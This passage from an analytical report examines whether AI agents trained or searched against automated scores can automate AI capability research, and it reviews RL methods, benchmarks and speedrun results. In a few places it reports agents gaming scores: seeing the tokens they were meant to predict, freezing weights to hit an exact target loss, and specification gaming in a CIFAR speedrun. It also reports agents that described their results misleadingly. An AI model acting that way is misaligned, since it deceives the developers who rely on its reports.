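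Mathematics also has much more reliable checks than capability research. OpenAI published roughly one group of results for every 11 problems it tried. That low success rate is not a problem when a checker rejects the failures. Suppose a company tests 4,000 ideas for improving a model, and 372 of them work. If its experiments detect all 372 but also give false positives for 5% of the rest, the company would approve about 180 useless ideas, about a third of all the ideas it approved.

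A result can also improve a mathematical measure without improving the one that matters for capability research. Another October result is a new method for multiplying matrices, the operation that makes up most of the computation in training a language model. The usual method for two n-by-n matrices takes about n³ steps, and the new one takes about n^2.25, down from a previous record of about n^2.37. For n = 10,000, n^2.25 is 1,000 times smaller than n³, but these formulas leave out constant factors, which can be enormous. One commentator whom Zvi quotes says that nobody has yet found a case where the new method is faster in practice. The result is a major advance by the measure that theorists use, but so far it hasn't made training cheaper.

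### From small tasks to frontier work

Even if a model learns to do excellent research on small models, its findings also have to hold for larger ones. The findings of Karpathy's agent held for a somewhat larger model, as Kahn reports, but Muon's advantage over AdamW shrank as models got larger. Developers can test promising changes on gradually larger models and drop any that stop helping. This makes progress slower and more expensive, but developers can still judge every idea by its score.

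Wei points out that some discoveries don't need to carry over to other problems. Machine learning normally aims at a model that does well on problems it hasn't seen, but in science solving one valuable problem can be enough, so a search can work directly on that problem until it succeeds. A company that wants a faster kernel for a chip it already uses can search this way, because it can test each version on the real chip. The approach is a poor fit for designing a frontier model, since each attempt would be another enormous training run.

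The model's research skills also have to carry over beyond its training tasks, and the evidence from mathematics is encouraging. OpenAI turned to open problems after its models had saturated its mathematics benchmarks, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. In little more than a year, the company's models went from contest problems with known answers to research problems that nobody had solved. If they were trained mostly on problems with known answers, the skill carried over very well.

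But unlike in mathematics, checking the answer to a more important problem in capability research often takes more computing power, because some questions are about how the largest models behave. An AI trained to do this research would get the least practice on those questions.

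## How models are trained on outcome-scored research tasks

Published attempts to train models for research use many small projects, each scored automatically. The method comes from mathematics and programming, where reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) works well partly because checking an answer takes seconds. In machine-learning research, checking a result usually requires training a model, so most design choices aim to limit the time and compute this takes.

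### The training loop

A developer starts by building an environment, a closed-off computer workspace where a model can work on one problem. *AI Scientist via Synthetic Task Scaling* (Cai and Behl, 2026) describes the environments in MLGym, a benchmark of 13 machine-learning tasks. The model gets a task description, usually a dataset, and starting code that works but leaves room for improvement. It then has up to 50 rounds. In each one it writes its reasoning and gives one command, such as editing the code or starting a training run, and the computer returns the output. The model can submit its work several times, and a scoring script turns the result into a number, such as accuracy or loss.

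The model must not be able to interfere with the scoring. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) built an environment from the nanoGPT speedrun in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*. During early development, models several times changed the network so it could see the tokens it was supposed to predict. The team then locked the evaluation settings and made the network predict one token at a time.

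Most of the reinforcement learning described below uses a method called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) or a variant of it, which compares a group of attempts at the same task. If attempt i earns the reward r_i, its advantage is

A_i = (r_i − μ) / σ

where μ is the mean reward of the group and σ is its standard deviation. The update makes the text that the model wrote in attempts with a positive advantage more likely, and the text in attempts with a negative advantage less likely. It ignores text that came from the computer, such as error messages, and it limits how far the model can move at once.

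Suppose two of eight attempts pass and receive a reward of 1, while the other six receive 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each pass has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The model then learns nothing from that task, although the attempts use just as much compute.

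A task is useful for training only while the model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. *Envs-FORGE* (2026) generates new tasks from tested ones by making them harder, easier or more varied, so that their difficulty suits the model being trained. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, instead give partial credit. An attempt earns 0.1 for correctly formatted reasoning, 0.3 for a valid output file, and the remaining 0.6 in steps as the result passes four levels of performance. Two attempts that both miss the top level can still earn different rewards.

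### What the feedback costs

A pass-or-fail reward carries little information when success is rare. If a model succeeds with probability p, each attempt provides on average −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits. That is 1 bit at a success rate of 50% but only about 0.08 bits at 1%, because almost every attempt fails, as expected. At a 1% success rate, all the attempts in a group of eight fail about 92% of the time.

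Suppose a developer wants eight attempts at each of 500 research tasks, and each attempt needs 40 hours on an H100, a common AI training chip. The 4,000 attempts take 160,000 H100-hours, or almost a week on 1,000 chips. At a 1% success rate, their rewards carry about 320 bits in total, enough to store 40 characters of plain text. Only about 39 of the 500 tasks would have at least one success to learn from. Training usually takes many passes through the tasks, and this is only one.

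Nearly all of this money goes on experiments. Pakhomov, Pakhomova and colleagues (2026) note in *ComputeWise* that the text an agent writes costs almost nothing next to the chips its experiments use. On their benchmark, which replays recorded runs on a simulated chip, agents spent only 52% of chip time on work the answer needed. They spent another 22% on unnecessary work and left the chip idle for the rest. Giving the agents a job scheduler didn't fix this waste, but a combination of prompts and ordinary code removed over 80% of the extra time they took to reach an answer. The experiments would be expensive even without waste. If the agents in the example wasted the same share of chip time, their experiments would still need about 83,000 H100-hours without that waste.

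A frontier training run uses far more compute than one chip can provide in forty hours, so developers train models on smaller substitute tasks and hope the skills carry over to frontier-scale work.

### Shrinking and generating the tasks

Zhou and colleagues at Meta cut running time by shrinking the datasets. They started from 60 tasks in MLE-bench, a benchmark built from Kaggle data-science competitions. Running the code for one of these tasks took 196 seconds on average. Eight attempts of 20 runs each would take almost nine hours if run one after another.

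The team used language models to turn the 60 tasks into 848 new ones with only 50 to 200 examples each. For example, a task about classifying animal pictures could become one about detecting road damage. A program draws the pictures and calculates the correct labels from a hidden rule, so nobody has to label them by hand. A run then took 14 seconds, which cut the nine hours to under 40 minutes.

The researchers trained three open-weight Qwen3 models on these tasks with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, and tested them on 22 real competitions. After training, the 8-billion-parameter model reached medal-winning scores in five competitions, up from three. The 14-billion model went from four to five, and the 30-billion model from three to six. The paper reports relative improvements of up to 100%, which corresponds to the largest model's three extra medals. Training the same models to imitate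 a stronger model's attempts at the 60 original tasks gave the largest model two more medals but didn't increase the count for the two smaller ones. The gains from reinforcement learning also depended on the software that ran the agent. With AIDE, the largest model won three medals both before and after training. The results suggest that training on tiny artificial datasets helps with real ones, but 22 competitions are too few to show by how much.

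Cai and Behl had GPT-5 invent tasks. It proposed 1,000 machine-learning topics, and for each one it wrote a task, chose a dataset and produced starting code and a scoring script. Their pipeline searched Hugging Face to check that the dataset existed. A GPT-5 agent then tried the task, and the pipeline returned any errors to the model to fix. About 500 tasks remained. The researchers aimed to collect 256 GPT-5 attempts at each task, kept between 30,000 and 34,000 attempts in total, and trained two small Qwen3 models to imitate them. The 4-billion-parameter model's combined score on MLGym rose by 9%, and the 8-billion-parameter model's rose by 12%.

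The scores played almost no part in the training, so this isn't evidence about outcome-based feedback. Cai and Behl kept any attempt that led to at least one valid submission and wasn't too long, whatever its score. They say reinforcement learning is difficult here because attempts may involve long training jobs and tasks are scored on very different scales. They also can't tell how much of the gain came from getting used to MLGym's format, which all their tasks shared. The training data contained no solutions to problems that GPT-5 couldn't solve, which limits what a model can learn by imitation.

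*Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes DiscoGen, a program that assembles tasks from interchangeable parts. In one example, the agent has to write the loss function and the network for a reinforcement-learning program, starting from empty functions. It can experiment with a simulated robot called Ant and a video game called Freeway. The final score comes from two other environments, whose code DiscoGen creates only after the agent has finished. The agent therefore does well only if its algorithm works on problems the agent hasn't seen. Most earlier benchmarks tested an algorithm on the same problem the agent had used to develop it.

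The number of possible tasks grows quickly. For an area of machine learning with m parts that an agent might rewrite, d datasets and b software variants, DiscoGen can produce

6b × (2^m − 1) × (3^d − 2^(d+1) + 1)

tasks. The 6 comes from three measures of success and two kinds of starting code. The first bracket counts the ways to choose at least one part to rewrite. The second counts the ways to use each dataset for experiments, for the hidden test or not at all, with at least one dataset in each of the first two roles. Language modelling has three parts, four datasets and two variants, which gives 12 × 7 × 50 = 4,200 tasks. Across all areas the total is about 99 billion, but 98% of these come from a single area that happens to have 17 datasets. Many of them differ only in which datasets they use, so the total greatly overstates the variety.

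Goldie and colleagues used these tasks to improve an agent's prompt rather than its weights. A second model rewrote the prompt 30 times after seeing the agent's results on 1, 5, 10 or 30 different tasks. The prompt based on 30 tasks worked best. On new tasks from the same areas, it scored about 100 Elo points higher than the prompt based on one task, which corresponds to winning about 64% of comparisons. In areas that the second model hadn't seen, the lead was 41 points, or about a 56% win rate, and the margins of error overlapped. Using a greater variety of tasks seems to help, but this experiment doesn't show whether the same would be true of reinforcement learning.

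Developers can also avoid running most of the experiments. *AutoLLMResearch* (2026) trains agents on recorded results, so that they learn from low-compute runs how to choose settings for high-compute ones. *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (2026) uses a model that predicts how an experiment will turn out, and a small number of real experiments to correct its errors. Without the real experiments, an agent can learn to exploit those errors.

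### Search with fixed weights

A score can also guide research without changing the agent's weights. In Karpathy's autoresearch system, an agent edits the code that trains a small language model. If the metric improves, the agent keeps the change and builds on it. Otherwise it discards the change and tries something else, so the code improves over time. Each of the 700 experiments took about four minutes.

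Karpathy argues that agents can improve any metric this way if it is reasonably efficient to evaluate or has an efficient proxy. Kahn reports that Tobias Lütke, head of the e-commerce company Shopify, tried it overnight on a model trained on company data and got a 19% improvement from 37 experiments. Critics replied that Karpathy had mostly rediscovered AutoML, a set of older methods that automatically search for good model designs and settings. Karpathy answered that those methods were far weaker, because his agent can write any code, learn from earlier experiments and look things up on the internet.

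An agent that reads papers can try changes that no one listed in advance, which is a big advantage over random variation. But the score is used as it is in AutoML, to select which changes to keep.

Pairing a language model with an automatic check has produced some of the best-known results in automated research. *Autonomous Research Agents*, a survey by Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), describes several such systems. FunSearch runs every program that its model proposes and has found new mathematical results. Eureka has a model write reward functions for reinforcement learning and keeps only those that measurably improve training. Google's AlphaEvolve also belongs to this group.

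### Search and training on the same problems

Si and colleagues tried both approaches on two problems. One was the nanoGPT speedrun, measured by training time. The other was improving GRPO itself, measured by how accurately a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved mathematics problems after training. In both cases, one model described an idea in words, a coding model implemented it, and a cluster of chips ran the experiment.

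For the search, the team used Claude 4.5 Opus, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 with fixed weights. In each round, the model saw earlier ideas and their scores. It then wrote new ideas and variations on those that had beaten the baseline, and the share of variations grew as the search went on. Within ten rounds, the search raised accuracy on the mathematics problems from 48.0% to 69.4%. The best student in a Stanford graduate course with the same assignment reached 68.8%. The search also cut the speedrun's training time from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, but the best human entry took 2.1 minutes.

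The search did better than asking GPT-5 for the same number of ideas without showing it any results, so feedback helped. But GPT-5 and Sonnet soon stopped finding improvements, and only Opus kept finding them with more rounds. The best mathematics result came from Sonnet, which simplified the GRPO formula early and then tuned the settings carefully.

The team used GRPO to train Qwen3-30B, a much weaker model. On the speedrun, the model proposed 128 ideas per round. The reward for an idea was 1 divided by the validation loss after 25 minutes of training, or 0 if the code failed. Over 68 rounds the average reward rose from 0.194 to 0.246, but the best idea in each round showed no clear improvement.

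Meanwhile, the ideas became much less varied. Versions of two simple changes made up 51 of the 128 ideas at the start and 119 of the 128 by the end. One change replaced the network's normalisation method with an older one, and the other averaged the model's parameters over the course of training. The model also wrote shorter reasoning before proposing an idea. Si and colleagues think the reasoning got shorter because longer reasoning tended to produce more complicated ideas, whose code failed more often.

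The small differences between rewards probably made this worse. The baseline code had a loss of 3.255, so an idea that ran and changed nothing would earn a reward of about 0.307. The best idea from the search had a loss of 3.141 and would earn about 0.318, less than 4% more. A model would therefore earn more on average from an idea that always runs and changes nothing than from one that matches the search's best but runs only 95% of the time. The rise in the average reward could even have come entirely from fewer failures. An increase from 63% to 80% in the share of ideas that ran would have produced the same rise, even if all of those ideas had only matched the baseline.

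Reinforcement learning also used a lot of compute. Each speedrun idea used eight chips for up to 25 minutes, so a round of 128 ideas took up to 427 chip-hours and the whole training run up to about 29,000. Ten rounds of search with 80 ideas each took at most about 2,700 chip-hours, but comparing the two methods is unfair because the search used much stronger models. This version of reinforcement learning failed to find better ideas, though a stronger model or a different reward might do better.

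*REI* (2026) reports the same loss of variety in a model trained to improve recommender systems, which suggest products or videos to users. Changing the loss function often improves the score straight away, while modelling a user's multiple interests may help less at first but more after further work. Training favoured the quick gains, and the model concentrated on a few types of method. Keeping the weights fixed may not prevent this, since *Beneath the Diff* (2026) studies a similar narrowing in agents that repeatedly edit and test code.

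Si and colleagues briefly tried showing the model its earlier ideas, rewarding longer reasoning, and penalising similar ideas, but saw no clear gains. A more direct solution is to give the best attempts more weight than a plain average does. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) trains a model on a single problem and maximises the logarithm of the average of e^(βR), where R is the reward and β is a positive number. Larger values of β give the best attempts more weight. Suppose a safe approach always earns 0.5, while a risky one earns 1 in 10% of attempts and 0 in the rest. The safe approach has the higher average reward, 0.5 against 0.1, but with β = 10 it scores 5 on this objective and the risky one scores about 7.7, so training favours the risky one.

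This method combines training with search by updating the model's weights while it works on the problem. *HarnessTTT* (2026) gives a figure of 25,600 attempts per problem, which would take over a million H100-hours if each attempt needed 40 H100-hours. For now, the method makes sense mainly for problems where checking an attempt takes little compute.

### Where the published successes come from

Most published discoveries by research agents come from search with fixed model weights. These include Karpathy's 20 improvements, Prime Intellect's speedrun result and the best recipes from Si and colleagues. However, companies had already trained the models heavily, and Si and colleagues found that the choice of model affected whether more search helped. In mathematics, OpenAI's October results needed little search, and outcome-based training very likely explains much of their success. In machine-learning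 research, the published evidence that training helps is weaker and consists mostly of small models improving on benchmark tasks.

In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) trained Faraday, a 27-billion-parameter model from the company Inherent, to reproduce figures from published papers without seeing the figures. The model made eight attempts at each of the 242 training tasks per pass, and each attempt was allowed one hour on a seventh of an H200 chip. If an experiment was too big for that limit, the model had to design a faithful smaller version. Training ran for at least 461 updates of 80 attempts each. This comes to roughly 5,300 H200-hours, not counting compute for the AI systems that wrote code and judged the results.

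Faraday directs a much larger coding model, GPT-5.5. On average it scored higher than both GPT-5.5 alone and Claude Opus 4.8 on 73% of the machine-learning tasks it had trained on, and on 60% of 68 new tasks from other sciences. To test whether better instructions would have been enough, the team had another model rewrite GPT-5.5's prompt 24 times based on its results. The rewrites made no meaningful difference, so changing Faraday's weights seems to have added something that prompting couldn't.

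But Faraday's reward came from an AI judge rather than a simple measured outcome. Falck and colleagues argue that replication has no definite score to optimize, since a figure can look right even if the experiment behind it is wrong. The judge examined the code and the whole record of each attempt, and graded it on five criteria, including whether the experiment really tested the paper's claim. It also estimated how much each step had contributed, which gave the model much more information than a final score would. The judge's rankings agreed only weakly with those of human experts, although the experts didn't agree much with each other either.

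Faraday is therefore evidence that models can learn to do research by practising on small projects, but not that a measured outcome is all they need. The team also tested whether Faraday's skills carried over to larger experiments, using eight tasks that they expected to take less than eight hours on eight more powerful chips. Faraday beat Claude on five of them.

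## What research agents achieve when the score is given

Faraday had to decide how to test each paper's claim. Most tests of research agents require less, because people have already chosen the problem and the score. If measured outcomes are enough to automate capability research, agents should succeed on these tests first, and their discoveries should still help on larger models.

### How much an agent's budget buys

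In 2024 METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, built RE-Bench, an early benchmark of this kind. It has seven small research-engineering problems, such as speeding up a GPU kernel, each with a score. 61 human experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each. When agents and experts both had two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. But the experts gained much more from extra time. With eight hours they were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours, spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the best agent. The agents wrote and tested solutions more than ten times as fast as the experts, and one agent produced a faster kernel than any expert did.

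METR (2026) has since measured this crossover in dollars. An agent's "expenditure horizon" on a problem is the budget at which the agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent would achieve more than the person on a smaller budget and less on a larger one. The study used the main track of the nanoGPT speedrun, where entrants compete on training time.

METR first estimated what human progress costs. Two of the most prolific contributors said they had spent about 142 hours on six records that together cut training time by 9.8%, or roughly 14 hours per 1%. METR also used an AI model to estimate the effort behind every record from its code, then scaled these estimates up to match the contributors' own, which gave about 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour, a 1% cut in training time costs roughly $2,500.

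METR then let six models each spend up to $10,000 over five days on model calls and the use of 32 chips. The models started from a record of about 86 seconds, set in March 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 1%. At the human rate, $10,000 would have bought a speedup of about 4%. The expenditure horizon was $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5. It was zero for the older GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, whose apparent gains vanished when METR repeated the measurements.

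These horizons depend heavily on a rough guess of what a 1% gain costs people. If it costs $1,000, the horizon for Opus 4.8 falls to $120, and if it costs $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400. METR's guess is probably too low, since it leaves out the papers that inspired some of the contributors and the time they spent discussing ideas. The agents' gain doesn't depend on the guess, though, and it matches only one or two typical human contributions.

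The agents don't seem to have lacked computing power. They spent about 70–90% of their money on experiments, while the two human contributors had each spent only $3,000–4,000 on chips across all their records. One of them told METR that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute". METR thinks a more efficient setup would make the same gains cheaper but probably wouldn't make them much larger.

Most of the agents' changes were small adjustments, and the speedrun's maintainer described their work as "mostly fiddling with knobs". GPT-5.5 produced about 650 versions of the training program, largely by varying the same few settings. It also timed each training step and then rewrote the code that feeds data to the chips, which was a better idea. Opus 4.8 got most of its gain by giving the last stage of training, which uses longer texts, a larger share of the steps. The maintainer would have accepted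 about 70% of the two models' changes. The rest included freezing part of the network just before it reached the target loss, a trick that helps only with that exact target.

Even if $1,000 of agent time beats $1,000 of human time, a developer can't double the gain by running the agent twice. METR explains this by comparing research to picking apples. An agent quickly picks every apple it can reach, and more time doesn't help because the remaining apples are too high. *Expenditure on Agents* (Cunningham, 2026) describes a similar pattern across many kinds of work, where agents can do most tasks either more cheaply than people or not at all.

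*An apple picking model for AI R&D* lists some of the changes that worked in Karpathy's experiment: adjusting AdamW's constants, adding a multiplier to one part of the network, and changing the random seed. The first two might help another model, but the new seed won't. Karpathy called the adjustments real but not yet novel research.

### What newer models can reach

On this view, a better model matters more than a bigger budget because it can make improvements that are harder to find. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that METR's study left out several newer models, including Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

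Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* covers all three. The company, which sells computing power, had 18 models make 153 attempts at the optimiser track of the speedrun. Each attempt had eight H200 chips and no internet access. The agents started from a well-tuned baseline that needed 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600 by then. Fable 5 reached 2,726 steps in just under nine days, closing 82% of the gap between the baseline and the human record. Opus 5 closed 54%, Opus 4.8 39% and GPT-5.5 8%. These are each model's best results, and the company continued only the attempts that looked promising after a day, so luck probably affected the ranking.

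METR's agents started close to the record, where people had already made the easy improvements, while Prime Intellect's agents started well behind it and could get a long way by finding known improvements. The winning ingredients all resembled methods in the literature, and no attempt produced a fundamentally new one. Fable 5 closed 82% of the gap without looking anything up, which is still impressive, but it doesn't mean that the model could do 82% of the work of setting the next record.

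Almost every model came up with the same good ideas, but the stronger models ran better experiments. Weaker models dropped a whole type of method after one bad result, or took a crash in their own code as evidence against the idea. Stronger models repeated experiments with borderline results and retried failed ideas when the rest of the program had changed. When single changes stopped helping, Fable 5 began testing pairs of changes that made results worse separately but better together. This kind of judgement is sometimes called experimental taste, the part of research taste that still matters once the problem and the score are fixed.

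The loss varies from one random seed to another, which can hide a small improvement. It also varies slightly when an agent repeats the same program with the same seed, because the chips' calculations aren't perfectly repeatable. This second kind of variation is much smaller, so comparing two versions on one shared seed can reveal smaller differences with the same amount of compute. Prime Intellect deliberately didn't tell the agents about the second kind, but they discovered it in 42 of about 100 runs.

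A second speedrun also suggests that newer models do more than adjust settings. Entrants train a program to classify small pictures from the CIFAR dataset as quickly as possible. According to *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 gained mostly by shortening training from 10.5 passes over the data to between 9 and 9.75. Fable improved on a faster existing solution that the other two had failed to build on. Among other changes, it pooled information differently within the network and used the chip more efficiently.

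Newer models also help people work faster. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a small pilot in which participants used either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and had eight hours to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the other group achieved in eight. The pilot covered only one task, and nobody worked without AI.

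### Asking for a new method

A speedrun rewards any change that saves time, so agents can do well without inventing anything. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe InnovationEval, a test from the research organisation Epoch AI that requires invention. The agent starts with a strong existing recipe for training a language model after pretraining and must develop a new technique that beats it. Its technique is compared with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a published method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The test works only with models that haven't seen the SDPO paper.

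Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 GPU-hours. Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance. On a generous reading, Sol's achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. When Epoch compared results after similar running times and left out gains from repeating runs until one got lucky, only 15% remained. Sol also seems to have copied earlier methods it had access to. Both agents described their results misleadingly, so a developer would have to check everything they reported.

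However, agents also fell short when they knew of the published method. By the time Epoch finished, newer models had come out, and their training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO from memory, while Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method but gave up after several bad results. Epoch also gave Fable 5 the paper's text. None of these attempts matched the published gain. If agents can't reproduce the gain even when they know the method, then the 15% result is weak evidence of how inventive they are, because they might have had a good idea and failed to make it work.

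The human baseline is also unusually strong, because Epoch compared the agents with a method that worked well enough to publish. The typical human project probably does much worse. It would be fairer to give several human teams the same recipe and the same 3,000 GPU-hours, but that would be expensive. SDPO is also only one method, and the result could be quite different for another.

*MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is much broader, with 140 tasks in 12 areas of machine learning. In each task, the agent may rewrite only one component, such as the optimiser or the loss function. It can't change the scoring code or train for longer, and where it designs part of the model, a cap on parameters stops it from improving its score by making the model bigger. The editable part is just large enough to express every established strong method for the problem. Lyu and colleagues accept a task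 only if those methods, rewritten within the same limits, reproduce their published results.

The scoring favours methods that work across different settings. On each metric, the worst human method scores 0 and the best scores 0.5. If the metric has no maximum, an agent scores 0.8 when its lead over the worst human method is twice the best human method's lead. Each task has at least three settings, such as different datasets or model sizes, and the final score is the geometric mean across them. An agent that scores 0.9 in two settings and 0.1 in the third gets (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1)^(1/3) ≈ 0.43, which is below the best human method. The ordinary average would be 0.63.

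Lyu and colleagues ran the full benchmark on five models from early 2026, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The models fell far short of reliably matching the best human methods, even though they could see the code for those methods and try several times. They were noticeably better at tuning than at inventing. Human experts who assessed the submissions found few new mechanisms, and the agents often justified those poorly. Giving agents more attempts, computing power or background material didn't solve the problem by itself.

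This standard is demanding, and many human inventions would also fail it, as the fair comparison of optimisers showed. MLS-Bench shows that agents fall short of the best methods a whole field has produced, but it does not show how they compare with an ordinary researcher who has a few days.

Two other benchmarks suggest that having a new idea and getting a better result are separate problems. *InnoGym* (Zhang, 2026) found that some agents produce novel approaches, but these aren't robust enough to improve performance much. *InnovatorBench* (Wu, 2026) tested models from 2025 and found them promising at research that mainly requires coding. On long projects, however, they were impatient, managed their resources badly and relied too much on standard templates.

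### A fuzzy goal turned into one number

Anthropic's experiment with automated researchers produced a much larger gain than any of these. It addressed a problem in alignment, but the agents did the same kind of work as in capability research, proposing training methods and testing them against a score.

The underlying goal is fuzzy. People may one day have to supervise AI systems that are more capable than they are, and nobody can test that directly yet. Weak-to-strong supervision imitates the situation by having a strong "student" model learn from a weaker "teacher" model's labels. The score is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

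PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time, and the student would reach 80% if it trained on correct labels. If the student reaches 70% with the teacher's labels, its PGR is 0.5.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used a teacher model with half a billion parameters and a student model with 4 billion. The student had to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. Nine agents running on Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days. They used 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000, or about $22 per agent-hour.

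The agents clearly did well, but the comparison favors them. The two authors only tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent their own, and two people can't work 800 hours in a week. The agents could also submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. Wen, Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that this turned the test set into a validation set, so 0.97 may be somewhat too high.

People also helped choose the ideas by starting each agent in the main experiment on a different broad research direction, such as filtering the data. In a comparison, agents without directions progressed more slowly, finished with a lower score and soon crowded into a few approaches. But too much guidance also made agents do worse. In earlier trials, a fixed sequence of planning, coding and testing made them run full experiments before they had checked the idea with a smaller test.

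Some of the methods succeeded in directions that the authors had expected to fail. One, with a PGR of 0.75, keeps the half of the training examples whose labels best fit the student's internal representation of them, for instance because similar examples have the same label. Another, with a PGR of 0.78, estimates how likely the teacher is to be wrong about each example, combines this with the student's own predictions to correct the labels, trains the student on the corrected labels and repeats the process. Both methods use familiar parts but do more than change settings.

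To see whether the ideas worked elsewhere, the team tried two of them on datasets for checking mathematical answers and code, allowing new settings but no changes to the methods. The best idea worked on both. The other worked on mathematics but failed on code, because it relied on the student already judging fairly well, and the student was much worse at judging code.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues question whether agents need research taste if they try a wide enough variety of ideas. In their experiment, a training run took less than two hours, so nine agents had time to pursue many bad ideas. Variety is a much less convincing substitute for taste when each idea takes weeks to test.

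The commenter who objected that PGR misses the hard problem has a good point. Calculating PGR requires correct labels, which nobody would have in the situation the research is meant to prepare for. A half-billion-parameter model may also make different mistakes from a person. If a method relies on the student's own answers, people would have to know whether a more capable system's answers were honest before using them to correct their own. An agent can therefore push PGR close to 1 without showing whether its method would work when nobody has the correct labels.

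The Anthropic team partly accepts this, concluding that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can improve on without overfitting. That conclusion is close to the counterclaim about capability research, but the experiment also shows how much agents can do once people have chosen a measure, even when the original goal was vague.

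### From small models to large ones

Capability researchers have a more immediate problem, because they need methods that work on models far larger than the ones agents practise on. Karpathy's changes are one encouraging case. METR also notes that Muon, now widely used, was invented for the nanoGPT speedrun. Muon was invented by a person rather than an agent, but it shows that a contest on a tiny model can produce something valuable.

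The results for agents' own discoveries are weaker. The Anthropic team tried the label-correcting method on Claude Sonnet 4, using the company's production training system. The best version improved the result by half a point, which was within the noise. The large model's preferences between pairs of answers were too weak to correct the labels. The team suspects it asked for these preferences poorly, since it tried only one-letter answers, so a better version might still work. Even then, someone would have to adapt the method, which is more work than copying a setting.

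The speedrun's maintainer thought the agents' changes would be less useful on other models than people's contributions, which more often alter the network's design or the way the program uses the chips. Prime Intellect also doubts that methods from its own experiment would scale. These doubts make sense, since agents that choose among hundreds of versions on one small model will tend to pick whatever suits that model.

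MLS-Bench is designed to prevent this. If an experiment is scaled down to save computing power, the smaller version must still rank the known methods in the published order. This is a sensible check, but it can't guarantee that a new method will rank the same at full scale. A new optimiser could beat all the known ones on a small model and fall behind them on a large one, even if the known ones never changed order. The experiments are also small, with all 140 tasks taking about 705 H100-hours to run, or about five per task.

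Small gains are especially hard to confirm on larger models. If the 1.5% gain from Opus 4.8 shrank to a quarter of its size, as Muon's advantage did, about 0.4% would remain. If identical runs of the larger model varied with a standard deviation of 0.5%, detecting that gain at two standard errors would take about 2 × (2 × 0.5 ÷ 0.4)² ≈ 13 runs of each version. A developer can afford that for a small model but not for a frontier one, and would have to adopt the change without confirming the gain or leave it out.

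Small experiments can also lead developers to reject good ideas. In the Anthropic experiment, approaches that used reinforcement learning, or had the student learn from examples in its prompt, mostly failed because the student was too weak for them, but they might work on a more capable model. Developers won't discover this by testing promising ideas on gradually larger models, because they will already have dropped the ideas that failed on the small one.

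### The improvements so far

When given a score to improve, agents have made code faster, found better settings and combined known techniques in useful ways. The weak-to-strong methods are the closest they have come to inventing something. None of these experiments has yet produced a new training method that still works on large models.

Agents with a limited budget and a score to raise may use known ideas first partly because copying takes less work. METR estimates that an original contribution to the speedrun took people about eight times as much work per 1% of improvement as one copied from elsewhere. But this explains less about METR's own runs, which started after people had used most of the easy ideas and in which the agents still found little.

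The lack of invention looks odd compared with mathematics, where OpenAI's model came up with a completely new code to prove the Unique Games Conjecture. Agents may discard good methods before tuning them properly because a first score is much less reliable than a proof checker. OpenAI's unreleased model may also be better than the agents in these tests. Giving it the InnovationEval task would help distinguish the two explanations.

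If the limit comes mainly from the models' ability, it could move quickly, as the difference between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 suggests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are also getting harder to measure. If the limit comes mainly from noisy and expensive feedback, better models will still help because they run better experiments, but they will need a lot of computing power to show that a new method works.

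Engineering is already much less of an obstacle. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* reports that the agents completed all the engineering without human help, even in the test on two unpublished papers, whose authors rejected the agents' results.

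## Research judgement: choosing problems, designing experiments and reading results

Once agents can do the engineering, the quality of their research depends mostly on judgement, which researchers often call taste. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) defines research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. The last two make up experimental taste. In the optimiser project, finding a good problem meant noticing that few developers had switched to AdamW's rivals despite their claimed speed-ups. Retuning AdamW before comparing it with those rivals took experimental taste.

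A fixed score rewards experimental taste, because well-chosen experiments reach a higher score on the same budget. But it can't teach a model to choose problems, since every attempt works on the same one. GRPO, for example, calculates an attempt's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the attempt's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If a developer multiplied all of a problem's rewards by ten because it was ten times as important, every attempt's advantage would stay the same, and the model would learn as much from a trivial problem as from an important one.

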